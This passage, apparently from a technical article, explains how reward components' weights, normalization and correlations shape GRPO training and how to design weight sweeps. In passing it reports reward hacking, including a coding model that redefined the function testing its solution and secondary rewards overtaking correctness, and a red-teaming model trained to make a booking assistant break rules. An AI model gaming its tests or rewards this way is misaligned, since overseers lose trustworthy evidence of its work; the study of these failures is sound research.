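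Test designers have long dealt with the same problem. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, distinguishes the nominal weight of a part of an exam from its effective weight, the proportion of the variance in the total score that comes from that part. The formula is the same as the one above. In an illustrative exam, multiple-choice questions make up 60% of the score range and free-response questions 40%. The free-response questions account for 42% of the variance due to lasting differences between candidates, close to the intended 40%, but 68% of the variance due to measurement error.

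If an AI judge gives erratic scores for politeness, the politeness component may make up a large share of the reward signal, but the model may learn very little from it. Scoring the same outputs twice would show how much of that share is noise.

The share has two other limitations. First, when components are correlated, they have some variation in common, and the formula splits it equally between them. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, proves that a component's unique contribution is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. Second, a share can be negative. If the two components above had a correlation of −0.5, their shares would be 107% and −7%, meaning that the outputs training favours tend to score worse on the second component. By Lu and Jiang's covariance result, a small update would then lower that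 component's average, despite its positive weight.

The share also describes only the advantage, which is one factor in the update. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) writes an output's contribution to the gradient as its advantage multiplied by a second term, which depends on the output's words and their current probability under the model. Two outputs with equal advantages can therefore change the model by different amounts, and a component with a 96% share of the signal doesn't necessarily cause 96% of the change in the model's parameters.

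### How dominance changes during training

A component's spread changes as the model learns. Suppose the first component in the example saturates, meaning that nearly every output scores close to the maximum, and its standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.1. Its variance is now 0.01 against 0.09 for the second, so its share drops to 10% and the second component's rises to 90%, even though the designer hasn't changed the weights.

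For a component that is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the proportion of outputs that score 1. This is largest when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 99% of the time and generates eight outputs per prompt, about 92% of groups contain no failure, and the component has no influence on learning from those groups. A format reward can therefore have a large influence for the first few hundred updates and very little afterwards.

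This handover can be useful, since a model that has learned the format should go on to learn something else. It becomes a problem when the component that saturates, such as correctness in the assistant, is the one limiting a bad behaviour.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses how a secondary reward can take over from the main one under GRPO. In its model, the largest safe weight on the secondary reward differs between prompts and is zero for some of them, so no positive weight is safe for a mixture that includes those prompts. In its experiments, changing the reward weights changed when the takeover began but not the final outcome. A sweep that compares only the final models would miss this difference in timing, and a sweep of short runs might make a low weight look safe when it has only delayed the takeover.

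### Normalizing each component separately

One way to handle unequal spreads is to normalize the components before adding them. MO-GRPO does this within each group and gives every component equal weight. In the Japanese translation experiment, it raised the Llama model's win rate against its untrained version to 68.8%, with small improvements on both rewards. The corresponding win rates for the other two models were 76.8% and 88.8%, compared with 66.0% and 53.0% under GRPO.

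GDPO, which researchers at NVIDIA published a few months later, also normalizes each component within its group, but then applies the designer's weights:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then normalizes these sums again across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger.

*GDPO* motivates the change with a group of two outputs and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one output gets neither reward and the other gets one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second output gets both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. So GRPO reinforces an output that satisfies both requirements no more strongly than one that satisfies only one. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

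Separate normalization can't preserve every distinction. *GDPO* gives another example with three outputs, where the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, and says the method would give them non-zero advantages. With equal weights, the advantages would all be zero, because each reward is exactly the reverse of the other and their normalized scores cancel.

In the main tool-calling test, two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct were trained to choose software functions and fill in their inputs. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs.

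| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by std | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's gains over GRPO are modest. The 0% is more striking because that run used the same two rewards and reached similar accuracy but never learned the format. This may be because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in format when all the outputs in a group are equally correct. Without the division, those differences stay small compared with the much wider range of correctness scores on other prompts.

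Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths with rewards for accuracy and for staying within a length limit. Ordinary summed rewards gave an average accuracy of 39.0%. GDPO gave 13.4%, below the untrained model's 25.8%, although almost all its answers were within the length limit. Normalizing each component separately without GDPO's final batch step gave 38.8%, so separate normalization alone can't explain GDPO's low accuracy. The batch step, or something about its use in this setup, is a more likely cause.

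GDPO matters to someone reading a sweep mainly because it changes the effective weights. Dividing a component by its standard deviation is equivalent to giving its raw score a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is different for every prompt. A given difference in raw score therefore counts more on prompts where the component varies less, although a component that doesn't vary at all contributes nothing. In the earlier example, each component's share becomes 50% and stays there after the first component's standard deviation falls to 0.1. This preserves the influence of a component with a small scale, but trivial differences in a nearly saturated component can then count as much as large differences in an important one.

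Equal shares don't make components equally easy to learn either. When *GDPO* trained a small DeepSeek model on maths, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, and correctness fell as the length reward rose.

Jiang and colleagues propose weighting each normalized component by $w_k\sigma_k$. They say this gives more weight to components with a stronger learning signal, which is true compared with GDPO. But multiplying by $\sigma_k$ cancels the earlier division by $\sigma_k$, so within a prompt the components have the same relative weights as in GRPO, and only the overall size of the advantages differs. Their method reached 42.2% in the maths test, so this size may matter quite a lot.

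### Overlapping components

Normalization puts components on the same scale but doesn't remove their correlations. If correct answers usually have the right format, adding the two rewards counts their shared variation twice. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) work out how this affects the weights in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*.

Let $\hat{A}$ be the list of normalized component scores for an output and $\Sigma$ the matrix of correlations between them. The scores $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}\hat{A}$ are uncorrelated with one another, and of all the ways to decorrelate the components, this one keeps each new score closest on average to its original. Since $\hat{A} = \Sigma^{1/2}z$, the weighted sum is

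$$w^\top \hat{A} = (\Sigma^{1/2}w)^\top z$$

So a designer who writes weights $w$ for the original components applies weights $\Sigma^{1/2}w$ to the decorrelated ones. For example, if two components have a correlation of 0.5 and written weights of 1 and 0.3, the weights on the decorrelated components are about 1.04 and 0.55. The second weight is then 0.53 times the first, instead of 0.3 times.

Olaleye and colleagues measure the discrepancy as the angle between $w$ and $\Sigma^{1/2}w$, which is 11° in this example. In their tool-calling runs, it was 9.6° with two rewards, 16.0° with three and 20.7° with four. Most of the correlation between the rewards came from their design, which gave no credit for format, length or structure unless the output was at least partly accurate. They calculated the angles from correlations across whole batches, so they don't apply directly to GRPO or GDPO, which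 compare outputs for the same prompt with each other.

It isn't obvious that the discrepancy is a mistake. Olaleye and colleagues point out that this depends on what the designer wants the weights to describe. A designer might intend the weights to apply to the components themselves, and then correlation needs no correction. Alternatively, the weights might describe the decorrelated components, so that format gets no extra credit for moving with correctness. Or they might describe how strongly each component should covary with the total. Assuming both components have the same standard deviation, written weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 lead to three different rewards:

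| What the written weights describe | Coefficients to use | Second coefficient relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The components themselves | $w$ | 0.30 |
| The decorrelated components | $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$ | 0.03 |
| Each component's covariance with the total | $\Sigma^{-1}w$ | −0.24 |

Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, recommend the covariance version for indices that combine several indicators, because it makes each indicator's correlation with the index proportional to its intended weight. This version can require a negative coefficient, as in the table. There, the second component already covaries with the total through the first by more than the designer intended, and only a penalty on the second component can reduce that covariance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined six indices, including the Human Development Index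 and two university league tables, and found that correlations often prevented any set of non-negative weights from giving indicators their stated importance.

In a reward, a negative coefficient is dangerous because training will act on it. The method that Olaleye and colleagues propose, WAS-PO, uses the decorrelated version. For two components with weights $a > b > 0$ and correlation $\rho$, the coefficient on the second is

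$$v_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{1+\rho}} - \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the second term grows without limit, and $v_2$ becomes negative once

$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}$$

The reversal happens above 0.55 with weights of 1 and 0.3, and above 0.80 with weights of 1 and 0.5. It never happens with equal weights.

The reversal occurred in a maths experiment with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for stating the answer in a required format. Early in training the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, which gives coefficients of 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. Correct answers in the wrong format therefore got the largest advantages. Over 500 steps the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Under GDPO, both rewards ended at 0.86. The correlation fell quickly as the model abandoned the format,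 but WAS-PO used a slowly updated average of past correlations, so the reversal lasted long enough to cause most of the drop in format reward.

WAS-PO's other results are mixed. Compared with GDPO, it raised the weighted training reward by 3.8% with three rewards and 3.9% with four, and lowered it by 1.5% with two. Accuracy on tool-calling prompts that the models had not trained on was slightly or clearly lower in every case:

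| Number of rewards | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

The first two rows average seven runs and the last only two, and the differences between GDPO and WAS-PO in the first two rows are not statistically significant. WAS-PO also normalizes over the whole batch instead of within each prompt, so the experiments with three and four rewards can't show which change mattered. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new prompts. Their analysis is more useful for checking overlap before a sweep than as a reason to adopt the correction.

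### Two more ways to rescale

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) note in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of the total reward is the sum of all the covariances between its components, so a component with a large scale can control the size of the update. In their example, the variance of one of three rewards makes up 91.1% of that sum. CorrGRPO changes only the denominator of the advantage, replacing the covariances with correlations, which have no scale.

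This leaves the numerator unchanged, and so the relative weights too. By the share formula, the large reward in the example has 93% of the signal under both GRPO and CorrGRPO. The change affects how strongly the model learns from one prompt compared with another. It raised the average score on four coding benchmarks by between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points over GRPO, depending on the model's size. It also matters for sweeps, because the new denominator doesn't depend on scale. Doubling all the weights therefore doubles the advantages, which it doesn't do under GRPO.

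*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SA-MRPO, a variant of GDPO designed to correct for saturation. It multiplies each weight by $(1-m_k)^\gamma$, where $m_k$ is the component's average score as a fraction of its range and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal written weights, a component at 95% of its maximum gets a tenth of the weight of one at 50%. In maths tests, correctness was higher than under GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setup had only one training run.

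The correction assumes that the distance to the maximum score shows how much a model can still improve. If some questions in the training set have wrong reference answers, correctness may never get past 80%, but the method will still count the last 20% as room for improvement. The correction can also change which outputs training favours. Suppose an output is above average on format and below average on correctness, and before the correction, format adds twice as much to its advantage as correctness takes away. If format is at 90% of its range and correctness at 60%, the corrected advantage is negative when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. The designer may well want this, but it is a large effect from a setting that isn't one of the reward weights.

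The methods differ in what they do to a component's raw score within a single prompt:

| Method | Relative weight on the raw score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, CorrGRPO, DVAO | $w_k$ |
| GDPO (and MO-GRPO, with equal $w_k$) | $w_k/\sigma_k$, using the spread within the prompt's group |
| SA-MRPO | $w_k(1-m_k)^\gamma/\sigma_k$, using the spread within the group |
| WAS-PO | $(\Sigma^{-1/2}w)_k/\sigma_k$, using the spread across the batch |

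The same change in a written weight therefore changes a component's influence by different amounts under GRPO and GDPO. For the two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.3, halving the first one's weight cuts its share of the signal from 50% to 20% under GDPO. Under GRPO the share falls only from 96% to 86%, so the component still dominates. If the model's behaviour hardly changes in the GRPO run, the designer has learned only that reducing the component's share from 96% to 86% makes little difference.

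### What to log

Default training logs rarely contain enough to calculate these shares. Hugging Face logs the average score for each component and the average spread of the total within groups. According to its documentation, swift, another training library, also logs a standard deviation for each component, but calculates it across all outputs, which mixes differences between prompts with differences between outputs for the same prompt. If every output is correct on half the prompts and wrong on the other half, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the batch but no influence on GRPO's updates.

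The simplest remedy is to save every component's raw score for every output, along with the prompt and the training step. This takes very little storage, and the designer can later calculate how much each component varies within groups, how often it doesn't vary at all, how the components correlate, and what share of the signal each one has. Under GRPO, every group with any spread in its totals gets advantages with the same spread, so it makes sense to calculate shares for each of these groups and then average them. For GDPO, the calculation should use the normalized scores. If the method adjusts weights during training, the log should also include the adjusted weights.

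Shares are most useful when plotted over the whole run, alongside the outside measure at the same steps. If the outside measure starts to fall just as brevity's share passes that of correctness, the designer has a specific hypothesis to test in the next sweep. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for training image generators, recommends watching the average spread of rewards within groups, because a decline is an early sign of saturation. With a combined reward, the spread of the total can stay steady while one component saturates and another contributes more of the spread, so the designer needs to track the average within-group spread of each component.

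These records also reveal simple errors. In an early maths run, Olaleye and colleagues used a format reward that checked for JSON, but the maths answers weren't written in JSON, so every output scored zero. Varying that reward's weight would have had no effect, and a designer looking only at the trained models might have concluded that format didn't matter.

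## Designing and running a weight sweep

A designer may suspect from logged component scores that the brevity reward is making an assistant worse, but has to change that reward's weight and retrain the assistant to find out. A weight sweep repeats this with several weights. Much of the work comes before the first run, because the wrong measure or range of weights can make a harmful weight look harmless.

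### Setting up the runs

The designer first chooses the outside measure and decides how large a change in it would matter. A designer who waits until after training to choose can usually find some measure that moved.

The measure used to score a sweep also needs checking. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pose as an airline customer and lead a booking assistant into breaking its rules. For four of the twenty rules, another language model judged whether a violation had occurred, and its verdicts fed into the reward. Two human annotators agreed on 207 of 208 cases, but the judge matched their shared verdict only 39.6% of the time. In one training run, the number of actions the judge reported as taken without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a programmatic check confirmed none of them. A sweep scored by that judge would have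 favoured whichever weights produced the most false reports of violations. Mishra and colleagues rescored their models with programmatic checks for all twenty rules.

The next step is to measure the component scales by scoring a few hundred outputs from the starting model. The scores show how much each component varies among outputs for the same prompt, which helps the designer choose weights to test. For example, the earlier pair of uncorrelated components had standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.3. If the second component has a weight of 1, then under GRPO, moving the first weight from 0.5 to 2 raises the first component's share of the signal from 86% to 99%, so it dominates every run in the sweep. The designer would need weights from about 0.07 to 0.6 to move that share from 10% to 90%.

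The ratios between weights are what matter, so it makes sense to space the values by a constant factor, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. With evenly spaced values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the first step doubles the weight and the last raises it by only a third. Repeated halving never reaches zero, so zero needs its own run. Because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, a weight of 0.01 and a weight of zero can produce very different models.

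Everything except the weights should stay the same, including the starting checkpoint, the prompts, the number of updates, the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the evaluation. Cai, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this in *AirNav* when they varied two reward weights for a model that flies a drone by following written directions. Automatic schedules should also stay the same, but they are easy to overlook. For example, Mishra and colleagues lengthen the training conversations from 4 turns to 14 in stages, starting the next stage when the model finds violations often enough. If a weight affects how quickly the model learns, two runs at the same step may be at different stages. The designer can avoid this by recording the schedule from a baseline run and using it for all the others.

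After training, the designer plots the raw average of every component and the outside measure against each weight. The combined reward is a poor choice for these plots because its definition changes from run to run. The designer first checks whether each component increases with its own weight. If brevity doesn't increase with the brevity weight, the change in weight was probably too small to affect training, and a flat outside measure is little evidence of whether brevity does harm.

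### What the designs cost

Many designers just lower a weight they suspect and try again. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users of AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for programs with high scores, to reduce the weight of one part of the score if the search concentrates on it and neglects the rest. Getting the weight right may take two or three trial runs. That can be enough to find a usable weight, but not to establish why the old one failed, because so few runs can't separate the effect of the weight from luck.

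More systematic designs differ greatly in cost. In the table, $k$ is the number of weights that the designer varies.

| Design | Runs | Runs for $k=3$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component at a time | $k+1$ | 4 | Whether each component matters at all |
| Change one weight at a time, to two new values | $2k+1$ | 7 | Each weight's effect around one baseline |
| Grid with three values per weight | $3^k$ | 27 | Every combination of those values |
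| Morris screening with $r$ trajectories | $r(k+1)$ | 40 for $r=10$ | A ranking of the weights, with signs of interaction |
| Sobol indices with $N$ base samples | $N(k+2)$ | 320 for $N=64$ | Each weight's share of the variation in the outcome |

For three weights, the grid needs fewer training runs than Morris screening with ten trajectories. For six weights, the grid needs 729 runs, the Morris design 70 and the Sobol design 512, so screening becomes attractive when a reward has many components. These counts exclude repeats with different random seeds.

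Only the ratios of the weights matter under GRPO, so a designer can often fix one weight at 1 and vary the other two. The Morris design then needs 30 runs and the Sobol design needs 256.

Even a small sweep can take days. *Steering RL Training*, a study of ways to prevent reward hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model, reports about three hours per run on four H200 GPUs. At that rate, one four-GPU machine would need five days for 40 runs and 40 days for 320. Running three seeds per setting would increase those times to 15 and 120 days.

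### How one-at-a-time changes miss an interaction

An interaction occurs when the effect of one weight depends on the value of another. Recall the assistant with two possible answers. The correct but rather long one scores 1 for correctness, 0.4 for brevity and 0.5 for approval. The wrong but charming one scores 0, 0.9 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 1, brevity $b$ and approval $a$, the wrong answer earns more when

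$$0.5b + 0.4a > 1$$

Assume that training always produces the answer with the higher reward, and let the outside measure be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

| Brevity weight $b$ | Approval weight $a$ | $0.5b + 0.4a$ | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0 |

A designer who starts from the first row and doubles one weight at a time will conclude that neither weight matters. One who starts from the last row and halves one weight at a time will find that either change fixes the assistant, and may blame whichever component they tested first. The weights interact even though the reward is a simple sum, because training picks the answer with the highest total, and the bad answer has the highest total only when both weights are high.

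Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, call changing one factor at a time the most popular practice in the literature and prove geometrically that it is inefficient. If the possible settings form a cube with the baseline at its centre, every one-at-a-time change stays inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. The ball fills 52% of the cube with three factors but only 0.25% with ten, which is why Saltelli (2016) writes that such an analysis leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. The argument is weaker for rewards with two or three components, and nobody may want to use many of the unexplored combinations. Still, a one-at-a-time sweep can't detect interactions between weights, however many values it includes.

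Sobol indices measure interactions by dividing up the variance of the outcome. Let $Y$ be the outside measure, and let the weights vary independently over their chosen ranges. The first-order index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid w_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

To calculate it, fix $w_i$ at some value, average the outcome over all the other weights, and see how much that average changes as $w_i$ changes. The total index is

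$$S_{Ti} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid w_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $w_{\sim i}$ means all the weights except $w_i$. It measures how much the outcome still varies when only $w_i$ can move, averaged over the settings of the others. It therefore includes every interaction that involves $w_i$.

In the example, with all four combinations equally likely, $Y$ has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.1875. Its average is 1 when the brevity weight is low and 0.5 when it is high. Those two averages have a variance of 0.0625, so the brevity weight's first-order index is 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3. The total index uses the variance that the brevity weight produces while approval's weight is held fixed. That variance is 0 when approval's weight is low and 0.25 when it is high, which averages to 0.125 and gives a total index of 0.125/0.1875 = 2/3. Approval's weight has the same two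 indices, by symmetry. The gap between 1/3 and 2/3 is the interaction between the two weights. Both total indices include it, so they add up to more than 1.

Both indices depend on the range tested. If the designer had tested only 0.3 and 0.6, the outcome would have had no variance to divide.

### Morris screening and Sobol sampling

Morris screening is a cheaper way to look for interactions. It repeats the one-at-a-time method from many starting points. With four values per weight, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, the usual step moves two places along the list and so multiplies or divides a weight by four. One trajectory for three weights could be

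$$(0.25, 1, 0.5) \to (1, 1, 0.5) \to (1, 0.25, 0.5) \to (1, 0.25, 2)$$

This takes four runs and measures each weight's effect once. The measurement, called an elementary effect, is the change in the outcome divided by the size of the step. The example in *Sampling Designs*, the documentation for the Python package pyDOE3, uses ten such trajectories for three variables, which makes the 40-run design in the table.

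The designer then looks at the average and spread of each weight's effects. In the two-answer example, doubling the brevity weight has an effect of 0 when the approval weight is low and −1 when it is high, for an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread shows that the effect depends on the starting point, but not whether the cause is an interaction or a threshold in the weight itself. Since positive and negative effects can cancel out, ranking weights by their average absolute effect is safer.

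A Sobol design needs two independent random tables of weight settings, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows. For every weight, the designer makes a copy of $A$ and replaces that weight's column with the one from $B$. The designer then trains a model for every row of the resulting $k+2$ tables, where $k$ is the number of weights. *Saltelli Algorithm* describes a fuller version that also includes the reverse swaps and needs $2N(k+1)$ runs, or 512 for three weights and $N=64$. SALib, a free Python library, implements the Sobol and Morris methods.

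An $N$ of 64 is very small by the standards of the field. *Learning to Choose* (2026) tested a standard function with 15 inputs and obtained negative indices for the eight weakest, even with $N=25{,}000$. A share of variance can't be negative, so these values were estimation error. With 64 samples, a designer might identify a weight that accounts for most of the variation but couldn't rank the minor ones.

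*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes Morris screening as a frequent first step before an analysis that needs more computation. It also describes fitting a surrogate, an approximate model that is fast to evaluate, to a limited number of runs and calculating the sensitivity indices from it. A designer could fit a curved surface to the outside measure from 40 training runs, then evaluate the surface thousands of times without further training. However, the best policy can change suddenly at certain weights, and a smooth surface will show such a change as gradual.

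### Separating a weight effect from luck

Two training runs with identical reward weights can produce different models because the random seed affects which outputs the model samples and often the order of the prompts. Small early differences can grow, and *Steering RL Training* shows how much they can matter. Its model could earn the reward for solving a coding problem by redefining the function that tested its solution. In one set of runs, the reward penalized outputs that a 90%-accurate monitor flagged as exploits.

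Across three seeds, the trained models used the exploit 15% of the time on average, but only one of the three runs had learned to exploit during training. Most runs in the study either avoided the exploit completely or ended up using it in 40–60% of cases, so an average of 15% describes neither kind of model. *Steering RL Training* reports that looking at a single run "would often have led to incorrect conclusions". A designer with results like these should plot every run as its own dot.

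When failures are all-or-nothing, a few clean runs are weak evidence that a setting avoids the exploit. If a setting leads to the exploit in one run out of three, three runs will all look clean about 30% of the time, and ten runs will all look clean about 2% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is 63% after three clean runs and 26% after ten.

For a measure that varies more smoothly, the designer can put a confidence interval around the difference between two weights. With $n$ runs at each weight and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the 95% interval is

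$$\bar{Y}_2 - \bar{Y}_1 \pm t\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}$$

where $t$ comes from a standard table and is larger when there are fewer runs. If $s$ is one percentage point, the interval extends 2.3 points either way with three runs per weight, 1.5 points with five and 0.9 with ten. A sweep with three seeds could easily miss a real effect of two points.

Testing each model on more questions gives a better estimate of how good that model is, but not of how much another training run would differ, so it doesn't replace training more models. The significance tests in *Steering RL Training* have this limitation because they average each problem's score over the three seeds and then compare problems. They show that those trained models differ, but don't fully account for how a fourth seed's results might differ.

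Noise also distorts the Morris and Sobol results. A common estimate of the total index takes pairs of runs that differ in only one weight, squares the difference between their outcomes, and divides half the average by the total variance. If the weight has no effect, the two runs still differ by chance, and half the average squared difference equals the noise variance $\sigma^2$. The useless weight then gets a total index of

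$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

If half of all the variation comes from seeds, this is 0.5. Seed variation inflates the average size of a Morris effect in the same way. Repeating some settings gives an estimate of $\sigma^2$. Another option is to include a dummy component that gives every output the same score. Under GRPO its weight can't affect training, so any influence it appears to have is noise.

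### What "insensitive" means in published sweeps

A claim that a system is insensitive to its reward weights holds only for the range of weights and the measure tested. Cai and colleagues' drone study illustrates both limits. Their reward had components for getting closer to the next landmark, facing the right way, stopping at the right time and producing valid output. They trained nine models with GRPO, giving the distance and heading rewards weights of 0.5, 1 or 2, and measured how often the drone finished near its target in places it had not seen.

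| Distance weight | Heading weight 0.5 | Heading weight 1 | Heading weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.83% | 51.46% | 51.32% |
| 1 | 51.20% | 51.82% | 51.41% |
| 2 | 50.42% | 50.95% | 50.63% |

All nine results lie within 1.4 percentage points, and Cai and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the precise choice of weights. They give one result per setting, which would normally leave open whether the small differences are real. In this grid, though, adding the overall average, one adjustment for the distance weight and one for the heading weight gives a total within 0.12 points of each result. Large random differences between runs would probably have spoiled this pattern, so the noise was probably small, and raising the distance weight from 1 to 2 probably did make the result about 0.8 points worse. A sweep that varied one weight at a time, with one run per setting, couldn't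 have provided this evidence.

The conclusion applies only to a fourfold range of each weight. When Cai and colleagues removed the distance and heading rewards, success fell from 51.82% to 46.00%, so there must be a much steeper drop somewhere between weights of 0.5 and zero. Removing the stopping reward lowered success to 47.65%, but the sweep didn't vary that weight. The grid also reports only the success rate, so a drone that takes a much longer route to the target counts the same as one that takes a shorter route. A designer couldn't use the grid to check for wasted battery or flights over private gardens.

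*MENTOR* trained a small model to use software tools, rewarding it for a correct answer, for choosing the same tools as a larger teacher model, and for making valid tool calls. The default weights were 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Its sweep used more measures, recording scores on three sets of test tasks and an alignment score for how well the small model's tool use matched the teacher's. The default scored 27.95 in maths, 31.52 in tool calling, 21.08 in retrieval and 88.63 for alignment. The table shows how much the scores at each other setting differed from the default's.

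| Change to the default weights | Maths | Tool calling | Retrieval | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness raised to 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.58 | −1.16 | −1.92 |
| Correctness lowered to 0.5 | −1.11 | −0.77 | −0.86 | −0.42 |
| Teacher's tools lowered to 0.1 | −0.63 | −1.01 | −1.04 | −2.20 |
| Teacher's tools raised to 0.5 | −0.64 | −0.50 | −0.54 | +0.32 |
| Validity removed | −0.98 | −1.34 | −2.46 | −1.61 |
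| Validity raised to 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| All three set to 0.33 | −0.89 | −0.78 | −0.67 | −0.58 |

The alignment score rises with the weight on the teacher's tools, as it should. Removing the validity reward produces the largest drop on any task, in retrieval, and *MENTOR* links this drop to a higher rate of failed tool calls. The result is fairly convincing because it has a plausible mechanism.

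The smaller differences are harder to trust because each setting had only one training run, which *MENTOR* evaluated three times. The default scores 27.95 in maths here but 28.63 in the main results, which average ten runs of what appears to be the same setup. Four of the seven alternatives differ from the default in maths by less than this gap of 0.68. All seven are worse than the default on all three sets of tasks, but one lucky default run would produce the same pattern. Because every comparison in a design like this uses the baseline, it should have the most seeds.

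The step sizes also vary. The correctness weight rises 43%, from 0.7 to 1.0, while the validity weight triples. The table therefore can't show which component is more sensitive to the same proportional change in weight.

In their sweep, Mishra and colleagues changed only the weight on plausibility, a reward component that penalizes messages a real customer wouldn't write. They halved and doubled the weight, and compared models at the same training step. They measured coverage, the proportion of the booking assistant's twenty rules that the model got the assistant to break at least once in 50 conversations.

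| Plausibility weight | Coverage | Violations per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 156 |
| Default | 50% | 144 |
| Double | 45% | 150 |

The one difference in coverage in the table is 5 points, or one rule, which is the smallest possible. A single trained model tested on three separate samples of 50 conversations scored 50%, 50% and 55%, so a difference of one rule is well within sampling error.

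Coverage also has a ceiling that changing the reward weights is unlikely to raise much. Many rules apply only when the assistant books, changes or cancels a flight, but 461 of its 470 tool calls in one evaluation were searches. Because so few conversations reach a booking, a weight could make the model much better or worse at provoking violations during bookings without affecting coverage.

More importantly, the sensitivity table doesn't show how plausible the messages were, which this weight is supposed to control. With an early version of the reward that had only weak plausibility constraints, the model wrote messages of more than 130 words and often confused its role with the assistant's. Later versions greatly reduced the confusion, though they changed several things at once. The sweep supports the conclusion that doubling or halving this weight has little effect on the number of rules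 broken, but it leaves open whether the model would still sound like a customer.

### A good success rate with the preference ignored

Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, measured both outcomes in a similar situation. Their weights adjust the movements of an already trained policy as it acts, but the same measurement problem can occur in a training sweep. A robot arm had to move a rod past six obstacles to a goal line. One penalty applied to getting too close to an obstacle, and the other to leaving the route the user had asked for. Jia and How varied the obstacle weight from zero to 1,000 and kept the other fixed.

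With no weight on obstacles, the arm succeeded in 35% of attempts. At a weight of 1, it always succeeded and followed the requested route. At 10, 100 and 1,000, it still succeeded 90% of the time, but at large weights it mostly ignored the requested route and went around the obstacles some other way. It followed the route about as poorly as it had with no obstacle weight. Someone who plotted only success would have thought any weight from 1 upwards was fine.

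The best weight also depended on the step size, a setting outside the reward that controls how far each adjustment moves the planned path. Jia and How varied it along with the weight and ran every combination with three seeds.

| Obstacle weight | Success, step size 8 | Success, step size 16 | Success, step size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 100.0% | 93.3% | 55.6% |
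| 10 | 89.4% | 77.2% | 52.8% |

A weight of 1 is best at the smallest step size, ties with 0.1 at the middle one, and is clearly worse than 0.1 at the largest. A sweep at a single step size would have found a best weight without showing that it depends on the step size. The closest equivalent to step size in training is probably the learning rate, so a designer who can do a few extra runs should repeat the most important comparison at a second learning rate.

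Jia and How propose replacing the fixed weight with a rule that increases the pressure to avoid obstacles only when needed. The rule has a setting of its own, which gave full success anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000. Because the rule puts avoiding obstacles strictly before the other goal, it suits cases where no preference for the other goal should excuse a collision, but not cases where the designer wants a trade-off.

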